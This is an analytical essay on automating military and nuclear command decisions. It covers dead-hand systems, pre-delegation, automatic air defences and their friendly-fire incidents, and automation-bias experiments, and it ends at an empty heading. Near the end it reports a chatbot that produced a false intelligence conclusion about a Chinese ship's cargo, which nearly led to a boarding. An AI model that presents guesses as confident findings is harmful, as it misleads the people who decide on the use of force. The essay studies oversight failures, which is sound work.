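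Perimeter returned to the news in 2025, during an online quarrel between Donald Trump and Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president. On 31 July Medvedev reminded Trump of the dangers of the Dead Hand. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response, without saying whether they were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered. The exchange revealed nothing new about Perimeter, but it showed that the system's reputation can be useful as a threat, and that an American president might move forces in response to such a threat.

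### Leaving the decision to people

Other nuclear powers have faced the same problem and relied more on people. President Dwight Eisenhower feared that a surprise attack on Washington would leave nobody able to authorise a response, so he allowed senior American commanders to use nuclear weapons if there was no time to get a decision from the president or a successor. Giving subordinates authority in advance, to use under stated conditions, is called pre-delegation. American officers held these standing orders from 1957 to 1968, and detailed instructions reached the commanders in 1959.

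It carried some of the same dangers as Perimeter. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that a commander who faced a large Soviet military action and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. A broken telephone line could have had much the same effect as the president's death. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson's administration changed the orders to allow a response more limited than a full attack on both the Soviet Union and China.

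Blair writes that pre-delegation of some kind lasted until at least the mid-1980s, and he presumed in 1993 that it was still in force. He considered it the American version of the doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry" and more people who could give the order. From 1961 to 1990 the United States always had an aircraft in the air whose crew could order a launch if the ground command posts were destroyed. Thompson judges this arrangement stabilising, partly because Washington told Moscow about it.

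The United States also had command rockets. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System put radio transmitters on a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri, which remained on alert until 1991. After launch, the transmitters would have broadcast a recorded order to bombers, submarines and missile crews. People had to decide to launch these rockets, and crews who received the order still had to carry it out. The United States had seismic and radiation sensors that could detect nuclear explosions, but Thompson writes that it never connected them to the rockets, for fear of an accident.

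Some Soviet officials seem to have believed otherwise. Danilevich thought that the Soviets had copied an American system, and Korobushin said that American airborne command posts could activate launch orders with a recording of the president's voice. If such beliefs influenced the Soviet design, the Soviet Union came close to building an automatic trigger partly to copy an American system that never existed. Governments today know even less about the software in each other's command systems, so they could easily make the same mistake.

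Britain has perhaps the simplest arrangement. On taking office, each prime minister writes letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the choice to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command. Before opening the letter, the commander must establish that Britain no longer has a working government. One reported check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

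These letters keep the decision with the prime minister in one sense, because they can state exactly what he or she wants. But the prime minister makes that choice in peacetime, knowing nothing about the attack, and cannot change it once it matters. A commander has to judge whether the conditions hold and could ignore the letter. People are also unpredictable in this role. Denis Healey, a defence secretary in the 1960s who would have decided for the prime minister in some circumstances, said decades later that he would not have retaliated.

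All three countries have arranged for their leaders to delegate this decision. The narrow claim still holds, because in every arrangement that a state probably deployed, somebody had to act before the weapons launched. States may have preferred to rely on people for practical reasons. Officers in a bunker or a submarine can notice something that the designers did not foresee, and they can refuse to launch, though a leader who wants certain retaliation may consider the ability to refuse a defect.

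### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, specialists in nuclear deterrence who had taught Air Force officers, proposed in the online journal *War on the Rocks* that the United States consider an automated system of its own, which would use AI to detect an attack and direct the American response according to decisions made in advance. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between detection and impact and might leave a president no chance to decide. They returned to the subject in the same journal in March 2024 with *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

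The first article met quick opposition. Luke O'Brien replied in *War on the Rocks* the following month that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, said that nobody was keener than he was to bring AI into the department, but he made an exception for nuclear command and control.

Lowther and McGiffin identified a real problem, since even submarines that survive an attack need an order from somebody. But their solution is more prone to false alarms than Perimeter, which waited for nuclear explosions, and those are hard to mistake for anything else. To respond within the missiles' short flight time, the American system would have to act on warning data, and nearly all such alarms are false. If it instead waited for explosions, it would no longer need to be fast, and officers in aircraft or submarines could be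 responsible for retaliating, as they were throughout the Cold War.

No American administration has adopted the idea, and official promises of human control rule it out. But Lowther and McGiffin knew the subject well, and they argued for it out of caution, because they feared that a president would be too slow and that an enemy who expected this would attack. Their proposal counts against the view that no informed person would want a machine to launch nuclear weapons. By the delegation rule, a state that shares their fear has much more to gain from a machine.

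### Poseidon

Russia has also automated more of what a weapon does after launch. Poseidon, which Putin announced in 2018, is a very large torpedo with a nuclear reactor and a nuclear warhead. People would order its launch from a submarine, and it would then steer itself across an ocean towards a port or coastal city. In October 2025, Putin said Russia had tested it under nuclear power for the first time.

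A ballistic missile steers itself for only about half an hour. Russian reports give Poseidon a range of around 10,000 kilometres. Even at 130 kilometres an hour, that voyage would take more than three days. Poseidon's software would have to navigate and avoid obstacles with little or no contact with its operators, because radio signals barely penetrate seawater. A war could end in that time, and Russia has not explained whether it could call the weapon back.

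## Automatic fire in air and missile defence

States have been much more willing to let machines fire defensive weapons than nuclear ones. Since about 1980, navies and armies have fielded guns and missiles that can detect a target, classify it as a threat and shoot at it without anyone approving the shot. They did so mainly because some attacks leave a crew only seconds to respond.

### Seconds from the horizon

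An anti-ship missile that skims the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth for most of its flight. The distance d, in kilometres, at which a ship's radar can first detect it is roughly

d = 4.12 × (√h_radar + √h_missile)

where the two heights are in metres and the constant allows for the slight bending of radar waves around the Earth. If the radar is 20 metres above the sea and the missile flies at 5 metres, d is about 28 kilometres. A missile just below the speed of sound, at 300 metres a second, covers that distance in 92 seconds. A supersonic one at 850 metres a second takes 33.

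The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the radar takes 5 seconds to confirm what it has detected, and the crew wants to destroy the missile 5 kilometres from the ship, a distance the interceptor covers in about 6 seconds. The crew then has about 65 seconds to decide whether to fire at the slower missile and 16 seconds for the faster one, with no allowance for a second shot. If the interceptor misses, the last defence is a gun with a range of perhaps 1.5 kilometres. The slower missile covers that distance in 5 seconds and the faster one in less than 2.

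Kania (2018) writes in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* that militaries automated air and missile defence because people cannot react fast enough to a saturation attack, in which more missiles arrive together than the defenders can deal with one by one.

People have also died because of hesitation. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship had an automatic gun for shooting down incoming missiles, but the crew had left it on standby.

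### What the person does in each mode

That gun was Phalanx, a radar-guided weapon that fires at least 3,000 rounds a minute. Aegis is a larger naval system that connects a ship's radar, computers and long-range missiles. Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles, and Iron Dome is Israel's defence against short-range rockets. Each can run in a mode where a person must approve firing, or in one where it fires on its own while a person supervises and can stop it.

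| System | Mode | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Manual | Searches, tracks and recommends firing | Presses the button to fire |
| Phalanx | Automatic | Also fires | Can order it to hold fire |
| Aegis | Manual, semi-automatic and "Auto SM" | Does progressively more of the preparation | Must act before a missile leaves the ship |
| Aegis | "Auto-Special" | Fires at anything that meets preset rules | Sets the rules beforehand and can stop the firing |
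| Patriot | Semi-automatic | Classifies objects and recommends targets | Orders each engagement |
| Patriot | Automatic | Also engages the targets | Can override it |
| Iron Dome | Crew approval | Predicts where each rocket will land and proposes which to intercept | Approves the launch |
| Iron Dome | Automatic | Also launches | Watches and can intervene |

Phalanx uses the crudest rules of the four. It classes an object as a threat to the ship based on speed and course, without checking whether the object is friendly. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett locked on to chaff, the metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse enemy radar, and some of its rounds hit the Missouri. Aegis applies more elaborate rules, which the crew can adapt to the local threat. When it runs in automatic mode, people have made a decision about a class of targets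 in advance, much as a president does with pre-delegation.

Crews can switch these weapons between modes in moments, so "human in the loop" describes how a crew has set a weapon at a particular time. A battery that needs a person to approve every shot in the morning can be firing without approval by the afternoon.

### What they have intercepted

The best-documented success is Patriot's in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions, and the ninth was probably a success. None of the nine caused damage or deaths. However, these missiles were slower than the Scuds Iraq fired in 1991. *Patriots hold your applause* (2003) also reports analyst Victoria Samson's objection that Patriot failed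 to handle Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles.

Patriot's record in 1991 is much less certain. The Army's claims of success set off a public dispute. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed the dispute by comparing two official Army studies with a rival analysis by two scientists at MIT. In the worst failure, which is not in doubt, a battery failed to track a Scud that hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 people. Congress's auditors found that a software problem was responsible (quoted in The Register, 2004). The computer's timekeeping had drifted during days of continuous running, so the radar was looking for the missile in the wrong place.

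Israel says that Iron Dome destroys around 90% of the rockets it tries to intercept. The figure excludes rockets that the system does not engage because they will land on open ground. Outsiders have disputed it but lack the data to settle the matter. In the Red Sea, American warships shot down hundreds of drones fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used Phalanx against a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away, some five seconds from impact. Nobody has reliably counted the lives these systems have saved, but a navy that gave them up would expect to lose ships.

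### What the Navy found about the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civil and military aircraft. Seven minutes later, the cruiser shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

Writers on military AI have drawn opposite lessons from this. Kania says that Aegis misidentified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much to question it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that Aegis correctly identified the plane as an airliner and that the crew rejected that identification. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which reports the Navy inquiry led by Rear Admiral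 William Fogarty, supports neither account.

The Aegis tapes accurately recorded the flight climbing steadily inside its assigned airway and transmitting a code of the kind airliners use, though military aircraft can use such codes too. But Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, which Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called "still a matter for human judgment" in his review of the inquiry. The crew therefore had no identification from the system, correct or not, to accept or reject.

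The mistaken identification began with a sailor at a separate device for querying aircraft. He selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas, but for almost 90 seconds he did not move the device's range setting to follow the plane, so it stayed set to receive replies from around the airfield. The device then showed a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, carried unusually far by the weather. The sailor announced an F-14, and another operator put that label on the commanders' large screen. The main Aegis computer never recorded the military code for Flight 655.

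The second error concerned altitude. As the airliner came within about 15 miles, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending and gaining speed, and by the end he was shouting. His console should have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the reports on without checking his own console, which would also have shown the climb. Two Navy medical specialists suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress who are convinced of one story unconsciously distort new information to fit it. Several crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at about the time of firing, when the aircraft was near 13,000. Fogarty traced one sailor's memory of that figure to the aircraft's height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

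Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of the threat and deciding to fire. He had said he would shoot at 20 miles but held off when the aircraft reached that distance. One officer said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The airliner's pilots did not answer the ship's repeated radio warnings, probably because they were busy with other channels. Rogers then turned the firing key. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had judged the aircraft no threat, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship.

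Fogarty concluded that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the information from his computers. The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist thought it might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that any single piece of information would have changed the decision with so little time left.

In this inquiry the American military was judging itself, and it placed much of the blame on Iran. Crowe later acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters, which the inquiry did not say. But the inquiry is convincing on the dispute about Aegis, because it relied on recorded data that contradicted both the crew and the Pentagon's first public account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that this account described the plane as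 diving outside its normal corridor.

The crew misread good data, but better equipment would have made some of it harder to misread. The querying device did not automatically follow the aircraft an operator had selected, and the large screens could not show altitude, which was one of the best clues to an aircraft's intentions.

The attack on the Stark also influenced Rogers's decision, and Fogarty listed it among the reasons. Crowe wrote that after the attack, American commanders received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. The Navy had made it easier to fire because the Stark had not fired in time, and about a year later one of its ships fired at the wrong target.

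### Patriot and the aircraft it took for missiles

In both Patriot friendly-fire losses of the 2003 Iraq war, the first mistake was the computer's misclassification of the aircraft. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew. The system had classed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classed as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), John Hawley of the Army Research Laboratory reports that American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, including these two against friendly aircraft.

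The Defense Science Board identified several causes. The equipment that Patriot used to tell friend from foe, by exchanging coded signals with aircraft, "performed very poorly." Training exercises had shown the same fault, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Batteries also had poor connections to other radars and command posts, so a crew often had nothing to check its own screen against. Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. This would have made sense against a heavy missile attack, but the task force thought it poorly suited to a war with nine missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights.

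Those figures show a base-rate problem that also affects early warning. Two wrongful shots in 41,000 flights is an error rate of only about one in 20,000, but real targets were so rare that 2 of the 11 engagements, or 18%, were wrong. The error rate per flight would have had to be ten times lower to bring the expected share of wrongful shots down to about 2%.

The operators played a different part in each loss. In the Tornado's case, a crew accepted the computer's classification and fired. Hawley says the crew had less than ten seconds to decide, while the British board of inquiry put it at about a minute. The board also found that the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad and that the Tornado's own friend-or-foe equipment had probably failed. Even a minute would have been of limited use to a crew with no other source of information, though the board thought a short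 delay might have let the computer reclassify the aircraft as its path changed.

In Paul Scharre's account of the F/A-18 case, the battery was in automatic mode and its screen showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, without intending to fire. The machine then had a target and working launchers, so it fired. People could still have stopped it, but they did not realise what the order would do.

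Hawley traces both losses to decisions made long before the war. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers had not fully fixed the problem and the crews' training did not include the warning. Patriot's apparent success in 1991, which scientists were still disputing years later, had encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question." Units also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. An Army board of inquiry described the crews' preparation as rote drills and called Patriot too lethal for people "trained to such a limited standard."

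According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air had "atrophied."

### Gettysburg, with poor data and a human decision

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's group had just attacked Houthi targets in Yemen and had spent hours shooting down the drones and missiles that followed. The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

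Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation, which was published a year after the ship fired on the jets. The two airmen in the first jet watched a missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. About a minute later, a second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet, whose pilot already had his hand on the ejection handle. The ship's crew had also marked a third jet as a possible threat but did not fire at it. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored.

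Unlike the Vincennes, the Gettysburg had poor data. The network that ships and aircraft used to share their positions kept dropping out. The equipment for telling friend from foe sometimes showed old information or attached it to the wrong object. By one account of the investigation, the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead also had faults. The sailors on watch did not clearly understand which of their identification tools were working.

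Even so, a person chose to fire. The investigators held the captain responsible and found that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information he had, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. He had a poor grasp of the situation, and his team could not help him regain a clear one. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had not taken part in planning the strikes from which the jets were returning.

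The public version of the investigation is heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot say how much each fault contributed. But the Navy had still not solved the problem that Fogarty found on the Vincennes 36 years earlier, when a crew already under attack decided too early what a radar contact was and then stopped checking.

### Did accidents take authority away from the machines?

In all these cases the United States kept the weapon and changed the equipment, training or procedures around it. After the Vincennes, Fogarty recommended no change to the rules on when ships could fire. Crowe endorsed sending Aegis cruisers to the Gulf because the Navy had nothing else as good against Iran's shore-based missiles. The Pentagon planned to improve the Aegis displays and give operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, and it disciplined nobody.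 After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and began 15 training initiatives. It also took action against the operators involved but did not publish what that action was.

Patriot is the best example of an attempt to return control to people. The Defense Science Board recommended a procedure with more human oversight of the system's major actions. Hawley wanted soldiers to make the real decisions, and wanted the Army to train them as experts who could recognise when the computer was wrong. The Army tried moving the decision to fire from two people in a van to a larger command post with more information. But in 2006 tests of this arrangement and new software, crews still shot at simulated friendly aircraft far too often, and for similar reasons. According to Hawley, these results were mostly ignored in the request to release the software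 to the troops.

Governments understandably preferred repairing these systems to withdrawing them, because a ship without Aegis or a base without Patriot would have been more exposed, and accidents were rare compared with the number of aircraft that passed safely. The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's missile defence in 2003 "a substantial success" in the same report that examined the friendly-fire deaths. That judgement was probably reasonable, but it means that once a military depends on an automated system, even a fatal error is unlikely to make it give the system up.

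### Golden Dome and the movable line

The next large step may be Golden Dome, the American missile shield that Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. The plan includes interceptors in orbit that would hit enemy missiles while their engines are still burning. The Space Force has agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies to build prototypes by 2028. The title of the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) indicates that one aim is to protect the national leadership from attack.

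An interceptor in orbit has very little time to reach a long-range missile before the missile's engines burn out. Suppose the engines burn for 180 seconds, and satellites need 60 of them to detect the launch and establish the missile's path. An interceptor 500 kilometres away that averages 5 kilometres a second needs another 100 seconds to arrive. These rough figures leave 20 seconds for a decision. A large attack would also involve hundreds of launches, and a person or a machine would have to match each interceptor to a target.

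General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that its command system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as a threat accelerated. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) support the programme but object that this does not specify who decides that the threat has accelerated. They also ask what would happen if a piece of debris looked like a launch, or if an enemy learned what made the system switch. They want the government to write and rehearse the rules beforehand, and complain that it has so far bought sensors and interceptors but not the part that connects them.

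Some of that work has begun. The first large Golden Dome tests focused on command software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). The Pentagon is also looking for AI that can make sense of a confusing missile attack, according to Peck's *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). Learned software may well be better than fixed rules at telling a warhead from a decoy, but crews would find it harder to question.

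Guetlein's plan is sensible as engineering, since there is no reason to accept the risks of automatic fire outside a crisis. But it would give the machine the most authority during a crisis, when people are most likely to believe a false alarm and a mistaken shot would be hardest to explain. Shooting down a Russian space rocket or test missile would be a serious accident if the United States and Russia were preparing for war.

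### Is an interceptor a fair comparison?

Someone who believes caution will keep AI away from nuclear weapons can accept this history and still consider it irrelevant. The worst of these accidents killed 290 people, whereas a mistaken nuclear launch could kill many millions. A ship facing a supersonic missile has seconds to respond, while a president has minutes, or days if the country's submarines are safe. Missile defences also encounter real aircraft and missiles often enough for engineers to find their faults, but no nuclear command can learn from repeated nuclear attacks. By the delegation rule, the same careful government should automate its interceptors and leave its nuclear launches to people.

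This defence of the narrow claim is largely right. While the US Navy was fitting Phalanx guns to its ships, missile crews still had to turn keys together to launch a Minuteman. Governments can evidently tell the two decisions apart, and four decades of using automatic guns have not led the United States to automate its nuclear launches.

However, the difference in deadlines is smaller than it looks. The Vincennes had seven minutes from first detecting the aircraft, not 16 seconds, and Rogers had more than half of that, almost as long as analysts think a president would have to choose a response. He spent it much as a president might, listening to summaries from people he trusted while dealing with another emergency. In those few minutes, a false report spread through the room and nobody had time to correct it.

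The history is more useful as a guide to how authority passes to machines. Patriot began in the early 1980s as a defence against aircraft, with operators largely in manual control. After 1991 the Army used it mainly against ballistic missiles, which are much faster, and each upgrade gave the computer more to do. Hawley writes that the operator's job changed "by degrees" from controlling the weapon to supervising it, while the Army's training and staffing stayed much the same. He describes no decision that crews should stop judging targets for themselves. A nuclear warning system could change in the same way, through a series of reasonable upgrades, until officers who used to assess the evidence were only confirming the software's assessment. Throughout, the government could truthfully promise human control of the launch decision.

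Patriot's operators believed a computer that was wrong, while the Vincennes's crew trusted one another over computer data that was right. Telling nuclear warning officers to distrust their software might prevent the first kind of mistake, but it would make the second more likely. They need to know when to trust it, and people usually learn that by seeing a system succeed and fail many times. Patriot crews had too little of this experience even in a war with 41,000 friendly flights. Officers in a nuclear command centre would have to learn entirely from exercises and false alarms, and better software would give them fewer false alarms to learn from.

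## Whether human approval works as a safeguard

A government that promises to keep a human in the loop is relying on a person to stop a machine's mistakes. That person may show automation bias, which means following the machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. They may also show algorithm aversion, which means rejecting the machine's advice when it is correct.

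Telling approvers to reject outputs more often does not solve the problem. Suppose an officer has no evidence except the machine's report, and rejects 30% of reports on a hunch. The officer will stop about 30% of the false reports, but also about 30% of the true ones. Let h be the share of wrong outputs that a person stops, and r the share of correct outputs they stop. The person's judgement adds something only if h is higher than r. Someone who cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones has h = r, however conscientious they are.

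### How an approval loses its force

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 approved the shot, but had no other information to check the computer's classification against. Their approval was therefore close to worthless as a safeguard before they sat down at the console. Strictly speaking, this wasn't automation bias, because the crew had no contrary evidence to ignore.

Evidence is also useless to an approver who has no time to consult it. If comparing a warning with the raw sensor data takes four minutes and the decision is due in three, the approver has to rely on the machine or guess.

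People find it harder to keep checking a machine that is rarely wrong. Suppose a machine makes one error in 1,000 outputs and a careful check takes ten minutes. Someone who checks every output will work for about 167 hours, or a month of full-time shifts, to find one error. Most people would start to skim. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation bias errors with a machine that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. So improving a machine can lower h, the share of its errors that people stop, even as it reduces the number of errors.

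Fear of blame can also push an approver towards agreement. An officer who approves a wrong recommendation can point out that superiors supplied the system and told everyone to use it, while one who overrides a correct recommendation has only their own judgement to cite. But Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than equally harmful action, which might encourage an officer to hold back from confirming an attack. This would depend largely on whether the command treats silence as approval. If an alarm goes up the chain unless someone stops it, stopping it counts as the action, and the same bias might encourage the officer to let it through.

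John Hawley's work on the Patriot missile system is some of the best evidence of how these pressures combine in a real weapon. In the Army's later tests, crews still shot at too many simulated friendly aircraft, even with a larger command post making the decision. More information and another layer of approval were evidently not enough for people who had never learned when to doubt the system.

### Two experiments with aircraft

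Hawley studied one weapon and had no comparison group. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured automation bias more directly in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. The participants lived in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and in cities in China and Russia.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by looking at the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. They practised five times without a time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. In ten more rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to answer and part of the aircraft was hidden. In eight of the nine conditions, they gave a first answer, received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst,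 and could then change their minds. In the ninth, they got no advice. The researchers said either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or that it was still being tested. Whether the advice was right was random.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to trust it too much, and this automation bias levelled off among those who knew most. If that is right, a short course on AI could leave an officer more likely to accept a bad recommendation.

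Kahn and Horowitz, joined by Laura Resnick Samotin, then repeated the experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. The researchers compared these cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They counted only rounds with AI advice in which all three features were visible enough for participants to find the right answer on their own.

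| Measure | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for the adjusted share | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |
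| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The headline figures of 3.9% and 9.0% understate how readily people followed wrong advice, because they are shares of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about one time in 12 and the public nearly one time in five. These rates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it.

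The figures for rejecting correct advice probably exaggerate algorithm aversion. About 524 of the easier rounds should have included AI advice, since 236 cadets each played five and four of the nine conditions provided it. The study counted 516, so its total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to reject. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so if the 44.4% counted as rejections were all real, cadets would have turned down nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. More likely, many had already given the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. They still conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias, which the data don't establish.

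The practice scores also complicate the comparison. With two answers to choose from, 52% is about what guessing would give. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser, particularly one that researchers describe as thoroughly tested. The cadets could do the task, so they could weigh the AI's advice against their own judgment. Adjusting for practice scores removes some of this difference, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

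The experiment has other limits. Cadets are not serving officers, let alone the senior officers who staff a nuclear command, and they were identifying still pictures in a survey where a mistake had no consequences. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had become common, so the later date might partly explain the cadets' advantage. The experiment also tested only half of automation bias, because it gave nobody a chance to notice something the AI had failed to report, which is how an officer would miss a real attack. The count left out harder rounds in which a feature was completely hidden, and a nuclear warning that the available sensors cannot confirm or rule out would be more like those rounds.

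### What the cadets' result is worth

Even so, the result gives the argument from caution some support. If people inevitably deferred to machines, a careful government could do little except keep AI out. The cadets' responses suggest that selection and training may reduce this deference. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's uses but also more worried about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, whereas the public agreed. Teaching officers to use AI may also teach them to doubt it, although the experiment cannot show that training caused the difference.

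This is a different kind of caution from the one the broad claim needs, because it lets AI in and relies on people to catch its errors. Its safety depends on fairly small differences in how well they do this. In the invented state discussed earlier, the machine alone would launch on a false alarm once in 1,000 years, and people alone would do so once in 10,000. Putting a person over the machine is safer than using people alone only if that person misses fewer than one in ten of its false alarms. The cadets' rate of 8.3% is just below that limit, though its uncertainty extends to 12.1%, which is above it. The public's rate of 18.2% is well above the limit.

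In a nuclear command, several people would check a warning, and an aircraft quiz cannot show how often they would be wrong. But nobody has published an error rate for nuclear officers, so a government that calls human approval a safeguard is assuming a rate it may never have measured.

The cadets' response to the labels is another reason for care. Across both kinds of adviser, they changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, although the label had nothing to do with whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues regard this response as well-calibrated trust, and outside the experiment it would usually be sensible to trust a well-tested adviser more. But officers in a nuclear command would also hear that their software had passed extensive tests, and none of those tests could have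 included a real nuclear attack.

### The ship that wasn't carrying nuclear components

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An AI chatbot had supplied the report's main conclusion. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

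*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts the incident as CNN's four anonymous sources described it. An analyst in Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which circulated in the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

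The chatbot made the first error. No account suggests that the intelligence it drew on was out of date or false, though CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The analyst then failed to compare the chatbot's conclusion with the evidence. Commanders were less likely to notice the mistake because the second use of AI had made a chatbot's guess look like any other intelligence report. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, said that bad analysts have always left out where their information came from. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. Keating (2026) quotes her in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* and calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias.

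A person caught the error by going back to the original evidence. Nobody has said publicly who did so, what made them suspicious or whether a rule required it. Keating notes that CNN's report does not explain exactly how the error came to light. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN as saying that officials "dug deeper" only just before the operation. The discovery may have come from a routine last review, one sceptical officer or luck. The difference matters a good deal, because a routine review would probably catch the next such error, while luck can't be relied on to do so.

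The officials also had advantages that a nuclear command would lack. A cargo ship moves slowly, and a boarding party can turn back at the last moment. If the report had been about missiles already in flight, the preparations that gave the officials time to reconsider would have taken all the time available.

The false report brought the forces of two nuclear-armed countries, the United States and China, close to a confrontation, even though no machine had authority over a weapon. One of CNN's anonymous sources said that the report "almost started a war," though a boarding seems more likely to have led to a serious diplomatic crisis. *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, in The Maritime Executive, reports that CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before and that the services have no shared guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they select targets.

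### The school in Minab

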